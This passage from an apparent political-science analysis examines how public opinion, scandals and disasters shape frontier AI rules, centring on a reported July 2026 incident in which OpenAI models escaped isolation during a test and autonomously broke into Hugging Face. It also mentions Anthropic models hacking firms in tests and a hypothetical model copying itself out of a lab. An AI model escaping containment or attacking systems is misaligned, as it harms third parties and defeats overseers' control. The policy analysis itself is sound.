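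Gilens had tried to get round this problem in earlier work by keeping only proposals on which two income groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns shows that this step creates a statistical illusion called Simpson's paradox, in which a trend present in two sets of data vanishes when they are combined. In an invented example, the first set contains proposals that the rich like more than the poor do. Those with 30 per cent support among the poor pass 30 per cent of the time, and those with 50 per cent support pass 40 per cent of the time. The second set contains an equal number of proposals that the poor like more. Those with 50 per cent support among the poor pass 20 per cent of the time, and those with 70 per cent support pass 30 per cent of the time. Within each set, proposals with more support from the poor pass more often. When the sets are combined, the success rate is 30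 per cent at every level of support, so the poor appear to have no influence.

This does not prove that politicians listen to the poor. Enns ran simulations in which politicians ignored one income group completely, and his corrected method still showed them responding to that group because the groups' preferences were so alike. He concludes that the data can't show which income group has influence. The data can still be used to compare the public as a whole with organised interests, whose views differ more than the income groups' do. His estimates imply that going from the least to the most popular proposal multiplies the odds of adoption by about 22, and going from the strongest business opposition to the strongest business support multiplies them by about 11. The difference between the two effects is not statistically significant, so the safest reading is that both matter.

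The data also don't cover the very rich, including the owners of AI companies. The statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns in an online exchange, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026), whether rich people rule after all. Enns agreed that influence probably rises a great deal near the top of the income scale, but said that a study of the 90th percentile could not show it.

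For frontier AI, the more serious gap in Enns's model is that it measures how popular a proposal is but not how much voters care. AI rules are already popular and could not gain much from becoming more so. The sociologist Paul Burstein looked directly at how much the public cares by coding the results of published studies. Opinion affected policy in about three quarters of the tests, and the effect remained strong when researchers took account of interest groups. The effect was also stronger on issues the public cared about, which supports Culpepper. But Burstein warns in his chapter *The Influence of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy*, in a handbook edited by Janoski, de Leon and colleagues (2020), that most of what researchers know comes from a small and unrepresentative sample of issues. They have seldom studied subjects such as drug approval, patents and transport safety, which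 are more like frontier AI rules than healthcare is.

Choosing issues differently can reverse the result. *Democracy's Denominator* starts from hundreds of issues on the national agenda between 1947 and 2000, whereas most earlier studies started from survey questions. It reports little or no relationship between opinion and policy overall, and a negative one on prominent issues. One explanation is that an issue stays prominent while Congress is deadlocked over it and drops out of the news once Congress settles it. If so, rising salience would be a poor predictor of legislation.

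Historians also give the public little credit. The political scientist Matt Grossmann compiled 790 significant changes in American domestic policy since 1945 and recorded what historians thought had caused them. In *Who has a say in Washington* (Sunlight Foundation, 2014), he reports that historians cited interest groups more often than public opinion, events or the media. But interest groups include campaigners as well as companies, and lobbyists' meetings are better documented than senators' private fear of voters.

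### Latent opinion and scandals

In 1961, the political scientist V. O. Key thought that public opinion influenced politicians mainly through fear. He argued that politicians worry most about latent opinion, views that people hold but do not act on, because they can't tell whether something will prompt people to act. Legislators may therefore obey voters who are not paying attention if they expect that someone could get those voters' attention before the next election.

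Culpepper and Taeku Lee, a political scientist at Harvard, think corporate scandals can do this because they offer a clear villain and left- and right-wing media cover them similarly. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler 2026) tested the idea by surveying 3,986 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, then giving them a newspaper-style article at least ten days later. A randomly chosen group read about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the private data of as many as 87 million Facebook users. The rest read a neutral piece about an ordinary retailer. In all four countries, reading about the scandal increased support for regulating technology companies. Those who read about it also said the issue mattered more to them personally. On a five-point scale, support for regulation rose by 0.32 points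 in the United States and 0.10 in Britain. The researchers had expected no effect on Americans, whose country is home to these companies.

The effect was about as large on the right as on the left. Among centrists and conservatives who read the scandal article, strong supporters of regulation rose from 36 to 50 per cent, which matters for any bill that needs Republican votes. But they had just read a long, unrebutted article, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would last after a company's reply or a month of other news. Readers who cared more about the issue also said they were more willing to sign petitions or contact their representatives, but saying so in a survey is easier than doing it.

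Culpepper and Lee's argument that scandals matter in the real world begins with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which tightened American financial regulation. According to a review of their book *Billionaire Backlash* in the magazine Prospect, they argue that the financial crisis alone was not enough to produce a robust law. In April 2010 regulators sued the bank Goldman Sachs for fraud over mortgage investments it had sold, and senators questioned its executives on television. A month later the Senate passed its bill. The timing fits their argument, but the House had passed its own version the previous December and legislators had a nearly complete bill when the scandal came, so the scandal can explain at most the Senate's vote and the strictness of the final text.

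### The Senate's 99–1 vote

The vote that people most often cite as a public victory over the AI industry took place on 1 July 2025. In May the House had passed, by 215 votes to 214, a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The ban was a clear example of client politics. A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, and a clause inside one attracts little notice. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the ban was in it.

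The ban failed because it also threatened the interests of groups that were already organised. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against it, as did 260 state legislators from all 50 states and 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. Children's online safety groups also opposed it. In the Senate, Ted Cruz had rewritten the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had recently passed a law protecting musicians against AI imitations of their voices, first agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions. She then withdrew from the deal and moved to strike the clause, which the Senate did by 99 votes to 1.

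The margin is weak evidence of how strongly senators felt. Republicans held 53 seats and could call on the vice-president to break a tie, so four defectors were enough to defeat the clause. Once it was clearly going to lose, senators had little reason to go on record defending it, and Cruz voted to strike his own proposal. The outcome had depended on a few Republicans, and the people who persuaded them were mostly state officials defending their own powers.

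Mass opinion helped indirectly. In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) say that voters and elected leaders overwhelmingly rejected the ban, and cite a May 2025 survey in which more than 70 per cent of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators involved in AI policy. But few voters can have been following a clause that one of its own supporters had missed, and a year later hardly anyone named technology as the country's main problem. Opinion probably made it politically safe for senators to desert the industry, since no one expected to lose votes by doing so. Senators were thus influenced by latent opinion rather than giving in to voters' demands.

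The victory was also incomplete, because the industry got much of what it wanted from the president within six months of losing the vote by 98. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told his administration to sue states over their AI laws and withhold federal money from them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, though. California's SB 53 took effect a few weeks later, and Illinois has since passed a stricter law, so Sanders and Schneier go too far when they write that the order "neutered" the states.

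### The veto of SB 1047

California had tried to enact a much stricter law in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down completely. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did several Democratic members of Congress from California. Elon Musk supported it, and Anthropic, after winning amendments, said its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Both chambers passed it by wide margins. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were.

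Polls commissioned by the bill's supporters found large majorities for it. A California Chamber of Commerce poll, with a question worded against the bill, found more opponents than supporters. The gap suggests that most people had no settled view of this bill, whatever they thought of regulation in general. Newsom could not run for governor again, so Californians had no direct way to punish him. The legislature could have overridden his veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it had not overridden any governor since around 1980.

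Wilson's theory fits the defeat of SB 1047, which had an entrepreneur but no scandal and failed at the last veto point. It fits SB 53 less well. Wiener introduced that bill after the veto, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after rejecting the first one, still without a scandal. SB 53 had no outside audits, no shutdown requirement and no ban on unsafe releases. Neither California's proposed ban nor the one in New York's RAISE Act got past the governor. Companies that can't stop a popular bill can still bargain over how strict it is, and few voters follow that bargaining.

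### Delay in Europe and inaction in Britain

The European Union passed binding rules on AI and then postponed some of them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Those duties were to apply from August 2026 but will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The Commission argued, correctly, that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed to comply. But large European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had also publicly asked for a pause in the summer of 2025.

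The duties on frontier models kept their timetable. One reason may be that they fall on a few developers, mostly American, while the high-risk rules burden companies in every member state, which can all complain to their own governments. The broad business campaign over the high-risk rules succeeded, and most Europeans probably never heard about it. This fits poorly with Smith's theory, in which such a campaign draws public attention and then loses. European officials and legislators wrote the frontier duties in 2023 after ChatGPT had alarmed them, without the issue deciding any election, which fits just as poorly with the view that mass pressure is essential.

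Britain shows that popular support can fail to produce binding rules even where a government is free to pass them. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the intention. Labour won a large majority in the House of Commons and faced neither a filibuster nor a presidential veto. Britons were also among the strongest supporters of AI regulation in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey. More than two years after the promise, the government has not introduced a frontier AI bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were holding it back to stay in step with the Trump administration. They were also courting American investment in data centres, which gave the companies structural power of the kind Culpepper describes. Breaking the promise did ministers little political harm because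 few voters knew they had made it.

### Is opinion better at stopping things?

These cases suggest that the public can block a measure the industry wants more easily than it can impose a new duty. *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, an essay on an online forum, argues that public opinion generally acts as a brake. Its examples include the failed repeal of Obamacare and the cancelled extension of the Keystone XL oil pipeline. American institutions favour the status quo because opponents of a new law can stop it at any one veto point, while its supporters must get it past them all. Gilens and Page's data are consistent with this. When a narrow majority of Americans wanted a policy change, the government made it about 30 per cent of the time. When 80 per cent wanted it, that rose to only about 43 per cent.

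Those figures overstate the public's power to block proposals, though. Most proposals fail whatever anyone thinks of them, so people who oppose a change usually get their way even if they do nothing. To show that public opinion is better at blocking proposals than at passing them, research would have to find that opposition lowers a proposal's chances by more than support raises them, and nobody has shown that for AI. The same institutions also helped the industry defeat SB 1047, because they protect whoever is defending existing law. In 2025, those defenders were the opponents of the moratorium.

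Public opinion has also clearly helped to impose new duties on companies. The best comparison is California's 2018 privacy law, which bound some of the companies that now develop frontier AI. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, spent about $3 million of his own money to put a strict privacy measure on the state ballot. While he was collecting signatures, the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke. He offered to withdraw the measure if the legislature passed a privacy law by the end of June, and both chambers did so unanimously. The technology industry preferred a statute that legislators could later amend. The campaign was a wealthy man's project rather than a mass movement, but it set a date when latent public support could become law without approval from legislative committees or the governor. The federal government has no equivalent of the ballot initiative.

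Public opinion therefore has an advantage in blocking change, but that advantage comes from the institutions and lasts only while the law stays unchanged. Once a state has passed a frontier safety law, the industry has to get a repeal or a federal preemption bill through the same veto points. Europe's delay shows that this protection can fail when the government that made the rules wants to loosen them. In Washington, the protection should be fairly strong from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers while a Republican remains president. Divided government may make the existing state laws hard to remove, but it will also make a stricter federal law hard to pass.

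## Focusing events and policy windows

Congress sometimes resists a law for years and then passes it within months, usually after a disaster or a scandal. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which may have been such an event for frontier AI. Members of Congress reacted within days, but Congress had passed no law by December. Whether that was a failure or an early stage depends partly on how political attention works, which the main theories disagree about.

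### Kingdon's three streams

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon used 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s to describe three mostly independent streams of activity. In the problem stream, officials learn from statistics, complaints or disasters that something needs their attention. In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, congressional offices, universities and lobby groups write proposals and slowly discard those that look unworkable or too expensive. The politics stream consists of the public mood, the balance of organised interests and election results.

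The streams join when someone attaches a proposal to a problem while the people in office are willing to act. Kingdon called that person a policy entrepreneur and that moment a policy window. A disaster or an election can open a window. It closes when the event drops out of the news, key officials leave, legislators feel that a hearing or a small bill has dealt with the matter, or nobody has a proposal ready. Kingdon thought a disaster was seldom enough by itself, and usually had to confirm a worry that officials already had or come soon after similar events.

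American drug law shows how the streams can join. In July 1962 newspapers reported that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, most of them in Europe. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years on a bill to regulate drug companies, aimed mainly at high prices, and his colleagues had removed most of its substance. By October Congress had passed a strengthened version that required companies to prove their drugs worked. The requirement was an odd remedy, because thalidomide did work as a sedative and the American regulator had never approved it for sale. Legislators who are in a hurry pass bills that have already been drafted, even when those bills don't fit the event well.

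### Why some disasters change laws

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and concentrates that harm on a particular place or group of people. Officials and the public must also learn of it at about the same time, which leaves companies and agencies little chance to prepare their own account of it.

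Birkland compared what Congress did after hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Hurricanes caused enormous damage, but hardly any organised groups were pressing for better prevention, so Congress mostly discussed relief. Seismologists and engineers were organised, and they used earthquakes to argue for research and preparation. When the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, environmental groups were ready and an oil spill bill had been stuck in Congress for more than a decade. President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later. The size of a disaster is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on the law unless an organised group can use the disaster.

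### Does attention fade or build?

The economist Anthony Downs was more pessimistic. In a 1972 essay on environmental politics, he described an "issue-attention cycle". At first only experts worry about a problem. Then something alarms the public, and people believe the country can solve the problem quickly. They gradually learn how much a solution would cost and that they would have to pay part of it. Interest declines, and public attention moves to another issue.

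Downs expected this cycle for problems that hurt only a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit many people or a powerful few, and are no longer exciting to hear about. Frontier AI meets the first two conditions, since it has hurt few people and a great many use it. It may not meet the third, because AI companies keep producing new reasons for alarm.

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that policy on many subjects hardly changes for decades and then changes a great deal within a few years. In the quiet decades, a small circle of officials and companies controls policy, and the public either approves of the subject or doesn't think about it. The circle loses control when critics give the subject a worse image and take their case to committees, courts or states that had not dealt with it before. The attention brings in more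 institutions, whose involvement attracts more attention. Nuclear power, for example, was overseen from 1946 by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a congressional committee friendly to the industry. Critics had ended the committee's control, and Congress had abolished it, before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

The theories differ most about an event that produces no law at first. Downs would expect attention to keep falling. Kingdon would expect the policy window to close, but another could open at any time, and an election might be enough to open it. Baumgartner and Jones would give less weight to a failed bill than to a change in who handles the issue, because new committees and investigations can make the next shock more powerful. Birkland's findings suggest watching organised groups, which can keep using an event after the public has forgotten it, provided they agree on what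 to ask for.

### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

International agreements depend on more conditions than national laws do. Past shocks have tended to produce such agreements when five conditions were already in place: an institution able to convene governments and draft a text, clear evidence of what had caused the harm, harm that crossed borders, governments with roughly compatible interests, and a workable remedy. These conditions come from a handful of famous cases, so they are better used as a checklist than as a general rule.

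The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, released very little radiation and killed nobody at the time. American regulators tightened their rules and the industry set up its own inspection body, but no treaty followed, because both the damage and the failings were domestic. The Chernobyl explosion in April 1986 spread fallout over much of Europe. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had experts and lawyers, and the Soviet Union was a member. Within five months, governments had agreed on two binding conventions, one on early warning and one on assistance.

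Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that some AI security experts had long said only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would move policymakers. But when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could already order changes at every American reactor, so many of the reforms needed no new statute. No federal agency has comparable safety powers over AI developers. The closest power is export control, which the Commerce Department used in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two models for about two weeks. Congress would therefore have to pass a new law for an AI accident on the scale of Three Mile Island to have the same effect.

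### The response to the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company had meant to keep isolated during a security test reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems without a human directing them. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give most of the dates for the first two weeks:

- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, without knowing whose AI was responsible.
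- **21 July:** OpenAI said that its models had done it. On the same day Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill on testing frontier models before release.
- **23 July:** House members introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. A White House official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, was monitoring the situation.
- **28 July:** More than 1,000 employees of AI companies published a letter saying that governments might need the option to "buy time".
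- **30 July:** Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during tests.
- **31 July:** The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026).

The Senate did less. According to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz had hoped to hold a session on AI bills on 29 July, but it fell through. He had been planning the session since June and was still waiting for the White House to approve a wider technology package, so the fact that the session fell through is weak evidence of how senators saw the incident. When the committee met on 5 August, its agenda covered children's online safety and chatbots but included no frontier bill, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's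 *Chairman Cruz Announces Kids Safety Markup* (2026).

State officials were quicker to use legal force. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and stop similar tests. One of them, Alabama's Steve Marshall, then subpoenaed the company under a state law against deceptive trade practices. He did not need a new statute, but a law about deception covers only part of the problem. In Washington, 20 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson for open hearings with the heads of AI companies.

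In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the incident and told the company his subcommittee planned to investigate. By 1 October a Republican objection had blocked Warner's AI safety bill in the Senate (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026). The Senate passed two of Warner's other bills, one on healthcare cybersecurity and one on customer service at the tax agency. A week later Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, released another framework for regulation (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). By early December House members had announced an AI safety caucus, but Congress had not passed a frontier AI law.

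### Was there a problem?

The incident is a mild example of a focusing event as Birkland defines it. It was sudden, and it was reportedly the first cyberattack that an AI had carried out with no human in charge. Officials and the public learned of it at roughly the same time. But the harm was limited to stolen data and compromised accounts at a few technology firms, and almost no voters lost anything. The incident mattered because it made larger accidents more believable.

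The break-in also confirmed an existing worry, as Kingdon thought a disaster usually had to. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, told Kahn and Forlini that it might not bring regulation on its own, but it came only months after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed American officials.

However, Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, the victim, complained that closed AI models had refused to help his staff analyse the attack because their requests looked too much like hacking. He wanted wider access to open models without such restrictions, and did not ask for protection. Nvidia then launched an alliance of companies to promote open security tools and cited the break-in as a reason. Campaigners for stricter rules therefore had to argue against the victim's own interpretation of the incident.

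Experts also disagreed about blame. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, the social scientist Hannes Cools argues that talk of a rogue AI takes attention away from the people who switched off the safeguards. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, stresses that the system planned the attack almost entirely by itself. Both can be right, but their views support different laws. A power to shut down models addresses the fear of an out-of-control machine, though it would have been useless while OpenAI did not know anything was wrong. If the problem was that the company disabled its safeguards and then failed to notice an attack for days, inspections and penalties would help more.

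Navigator Research's series comes closest to a before-and-after poll. The share of people picking AI as a priority rose by 4 points between December 2025 and August 2026, which would be a small effect even if the incident caused all of that rise. The share then rose another 10 points by October. A second shock is the likelier explanation for most of this later growth. In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. Some people may also have heard about the incident late, since investigators published new details in August. Answers to Gallup's open question hardly changed after either shock.

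News coverage seems to have dipped and then recovered. The July roundup by Lau and colleagues opened with AI security, while the August one opened with Meta's settlement of up to $17.1 billion over harm to children. This is only a rough sign, because it reflects one specialist publication's choice of lead story. Alarm was evident by mid-September, when *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their bill. Downs's cycle does not allow for a second peak within two months unless the two peaks belong to separate events.

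### Was there a proposal?

Some proposals in Congress came before the break-in and so cannot be a response to it. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a 269-page draft on 4 June. According to Roll Call, the draft already included public risk frameworks, licensed outside verifiers, deadlines for reporting incidents, protection for whistleblowers, fines of up to $1 million a day and the same thresholds of deaths and damage for a catastrophic risk. Warner had also called for government testing of the most powerful models before OpenAI admitted responsibility.

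Roll Call's account mentions no power to suspend a model, so the July bill's emergency orders may be new. Even those may owe little to the incident, because two days is little time to write rules on hearings, burdens of proof and criminal penalties. The audit requirements also became lighter between June and July, when they should have become stricter if the incident had been driving the text. The draft would have required licensed verifiers to make twice-yearly checks on every developer with more than $500 million in revenue. The bill requires a yearly audit of large developers and keeps the licensed verifiers for the very largest. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, had objected in June to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime".

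The Kill Switch Act is more likely to have resulted from the incident. It deals directly with loss of control, and Ted Lieu, its Democratic sponsor, presented it as a response to a model that had "gone rogue".

In mid-September no AI bill in Congress had a critical mass of support, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Hawley and Blumenthal wanted a testing programme at the Energy Department, Lieu wanted shutdown powers at Homeland Security, and Trahan wanted the Commerce Department in charge, with its work visible to the public. In Kingdon's model, specialists narrow the set of proposals before a policy window opens, but here legislators were still adding proposals after it had opened.

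The organised groups also disagreed with the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, which was probably more damaging. On 31 July more than 40 organisations signed Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), calling for an investigation and asking Congress to consider stronger laws. The event therefore had the kind of advocates that hurricanes lacked. But in the letter they endorsed no bill, and they asked Congress to preserve the states' power to adopt stronger protections. Two of the signatories, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, had attacked Obernolte and Trahan's draft in June because it would displace state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation had also run advertisements in Trahan's home state. The groups best placed to use the incident thus opposed a central part of the most detailed bill available.

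About a third of the signatories were environmental groups, and few had obvious standing with Republicans. The letter was therefore poorly suited to winning the Republican votes a bill would need.

### Was there political will?

The people who controlled the legislative process did not want a law. On 14 September President Trump called the danger from AI a "hoax". Speaker Johnson said the next day that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would give up America's lead over China. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, expected no vote. Several senators said AI regulation barely came up at their party's policy lunch that day.

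Other Republicans took the incident seriously. Hawley sent his questions, Nathaniel Moran co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act, and Andy Ogles signed the request for a briefing. Senator Thom Tillis disputed the word "hoax", though he wanted industry to write the first rules. None of these men could put a bill on the floor, and Congress produced mostly questions and publicity.

Surprisingly, Coxon's resignation in September had more effect on party leaders than the July cyberattack. LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that unnamed sources said the resignation was the main motive for the bill that Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating. But aides said the bill built on legislation that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress. Perhaps a named insider who gives up a job is easier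 to believe than a company's technical report, or perhaps senators were reacting to both events.

OpenAI also changed its position. Neither it nor Hugging Face had asked for more regulation in the first days after the disclosure, but by 9 September OpenAI was urging Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements. The talks still stalled, even though OpenAI's stated position was no longer an obstacle.

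Congress also had little time to pass a bill. Members left for their August recess soon after the disclosure and returned two months before the election. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats wanted Johnson to delay the next recess until the House had passed AI safeguards.

### Closed, or still open?

The argument that the window closed is that the incident produced letters, bills and a subpoena, but none of the bills became law. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass a kill switch bill that would have left companies in control of the switch, because he thought anything stronger "would be impossible" before the election and probably in the weeks after it. By 16 September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) called the chance of action before the midterms "essentially shut".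 The new state laws do little to change this. Illinois's governor signed the strictest one on 6 July, before anybody knew of the break-in. California's governor had signed two more by September, but legislators had introduced both in 2025. One has a state agency designate independent organisations to assess frontier models, the other sets up a register of AI auditors, and neither contains a kill switch.

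One argument that the policy window stayed open is that Congress can take more than a year to respond. It acted 17 months after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, and 17 months after OpenAI's disclosure is December 2027. A window can also reopen after it seems to have shut, so early judgments of an event's effect can be wrong. After the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, the House passed a mild accounting bill, while a stricter one made slow progress in the Senate. In June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom admitted to a fraud of almost $4 billion. Within three weeks the Senate had passed the stricter bill 97 to 0, and President George W. Bush, who had preferred the milder one, signed the final version in July.

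The parallel is imperfect, because Enron and WorldCom had cost employees and investors their savings and nothing in AI has yet done that. But more institutions are now dealing with frontier AI, as Baumgartner and Jones would expect before a large change. House Democrats were considering a select committee with subpoena power. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes the new House caucus, which includes one Republican, and a plan by Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, for a committee of both chambers modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. That model should worry supporters of strict rules, because the atomic committee promoted the industry it oversaw for much of its existence.

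The window that the July incident opened had probably closed by the end of September. The incident brought a problem to Congress's attention, but the proposals were scattered and the leadership was hostile. The November election has since opened a different window, in the politics stream, and members can use the incident as evidence. This window is narrower than the size of the Democratic victory suggests, because Trump can still veto a bill. Democrats and safety groups can do more themselves to settle the disagreement over state laws than any other disagreement. If another shock comes before they settle it, Congress will again have several bills and no agreement on which one to pass.

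## Which AI disasters would lead to rules on frontier models

The response to a disaster depends heavily on what people blame for it. The break-in at Hugging Face alarmed Congress but did not lead to a law, and more harmful events have not led to binding rules on frontier models either. In 2026, a strike in a war fought with AI-assisted targeting killed about 120 children at a school, and hackers attacked water utilities in 12 American states.

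### What a warning shot is

A warning shot is an AI event short of catastrophe that shows people a larger danger may follow. An accident is harm that nobody intended, and people may learn only its immediate cause. A scandal exposes misconduct, so people get angry at whoever misbehaved. In a near miss, harm almost happens, and often only insiders hear of it.

One event can fit several of these descriptions. Suppose a model copies itself out of a laboratory because an engineer skipped a check, and a colleague deletes the copy in time. The engineers would call that a near miss, and a journalist might call it a scandal. It is a warning shot only for people who conclude that the next copy could escape. The essayist Gwern made this point about Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot persona that threatened some users in 2023. In a comment quoted under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, an essay on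 an online forum, he calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because other people will see only an easily patched bug. Microsoft did patch Sydney, mainly by limiting the length of conversations.

Attribution therefore has two parts. People must decide whether AI caused a harm, and then whether the fault lay in one product or in how companies build frontier models. News coverage influences the second judgement. In experiments with television news in the 1980s, the political scientist Shanto Iyengar found that viewers who saw a story about one poor person tended to blame the poor for poverty, while those who saw a report on poverty in general were more likely to blame society or the government. Stories about a single rogue model probably work like those about one poor person, and lead people to want that model fixed.

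### Eight conditions

For a disaster to lead to real limits on frontier development, eight things have to be true of it:

1. It is likely enough to happen at all.
2. It is timely, meaning that it comes while rules could still prevent something worse.
3. It is visceral, so that people feel it and don't merely read about it.
4. It is sudden. People get used to a harm that grows slowly.
5. It is unexpected, because an event that people had already predicted gives them no reason to change their minds.
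6. People attribute it to AI, whether or not AI was really responsible.
7. It produces a backlash against AI development and not enthusiasm for more of it.
8. A response is available: somebody with standing has a workable proposal ready.

The first two conditions matter for forecasting and the last one depends on politics more than on the event.

A disaster that fails one condition may lead to no frontier rules, because strongly meeting one condition seldom makes up for missing another. Covid-19 killed at least 15 million people, but governments still disagree about where the virus came from and have done surprisingly little to prevent the next pandemic. If people feel a disaster but don't connect it with AI, they will demand a law about something else. If they connect it with AI but conclude that they need better AI for protection, they will demand subsidies.

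If a disaster had an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting each of the last six conditions, it would meet all six only about 26 per cent of the time. With a 60 per cent chance on each, the figure falls below 5 per cent. These figures are too low, because the conditions tend to occur together. An attack that killed thousands, for example, would also be visceral and surprise most people. Severity can also make up for some lack of surprise.

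How sudden a change seems depends partly on how the information is presented. In experiments by the psychologist Rachit Dubey and colleagues, people saw more change in the climate when a chart showed whether a lake had frozen each winter than when it showed the same trend in temperatures. AI progress is more like the temperature chart, because companies release slightly better models every few weeks.

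The eight conditions are hard to meet, but the milder rules on the ladder don't require all of them. California, for example, passed SB 53 without any disaster. The conditions apply best to powers that the industry would fight hard, such as a power to block releases.

### Six disasters and the laws that would follow

The table gives the most likely outcome for six kinds of disaster. These are rough judgements, and a deadly enough disaster of any kind could turn out differently.

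| Disaster | Condition it would most likely fail | Most natural law | Who would be bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted pandemic | Attribution | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | DNA suppliers |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | Attribution or backlash | Security standards for utilities | Utilities |
| Model outside its developer's control | Viscerality | Testing, containment and shutdown rules | Frontier developers |
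| Market crash caused by trading agents | Attribution to the underlying model | Trading halts and checks on trading software | Exchanges and brokers, as users |
| Military error | Backlash | Internal limits on targeting | The armed forces, or nobody |
| Harm to children from chatbots | Suddenness | Age checks and rules on conversations | Chatbot platforms |

A pandemic would be visceral, sudden and unexpected. But investigators would have to show that a person had made the pathogen, and then that AI had made a real difference. Researchers still disagree about where the 1918 influenza began, and a pathogen designed with AI may carry no sign that AI was used. A company that hosted the model might find the conversations in its records, if it had kept them and was willing to look. An attacker could thwart that search by spreading the work over several accounts and models. Doctors would also be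 using AI to design vaccines, which would weaken any backlash. Governments would probably tighten the rules on companies that sell synthetic DNA, which would help whether or not AI was involved.

Cyberattacks alarm people when they interrupt daily life. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainian customers for a few hours. The attack was technically impressive, but few people outside the security world remember it. In 2021 criminals broke into the business systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The company shut its pipeline as a precaution, and drivers across the south-east queued for petrol. Within a month the federal government had issued its first mandatory cybersecurity rules for pipelines, and the next year Congress ordered operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks. These rules applied to the companies that hackers target. After an AI-assisted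 attack, legislators could again regulate the targets, which would be easier than regulating the model. Developers would also argue that defenders need the technology, as Anthropic did in November 2025 when it disclosed that hackers had used its Claude model to carry out most of a spying campaign.

A model acting outside its developer's control is the disaster most likely to lead to frontier rules, because there is no foreign enemy or careless utility to blame. The remedy would also have to apply to the developer, since only the developer can test the model beforehand or contain it. But such an event may hurt hardly anyone, as at Hugging Face, which would make rules less likely. If it did kill people, lawmakers would already have a proposal to consider, the AI Kill Switch Act, which lists ten deaths as a possible trigger for a shutdown order.

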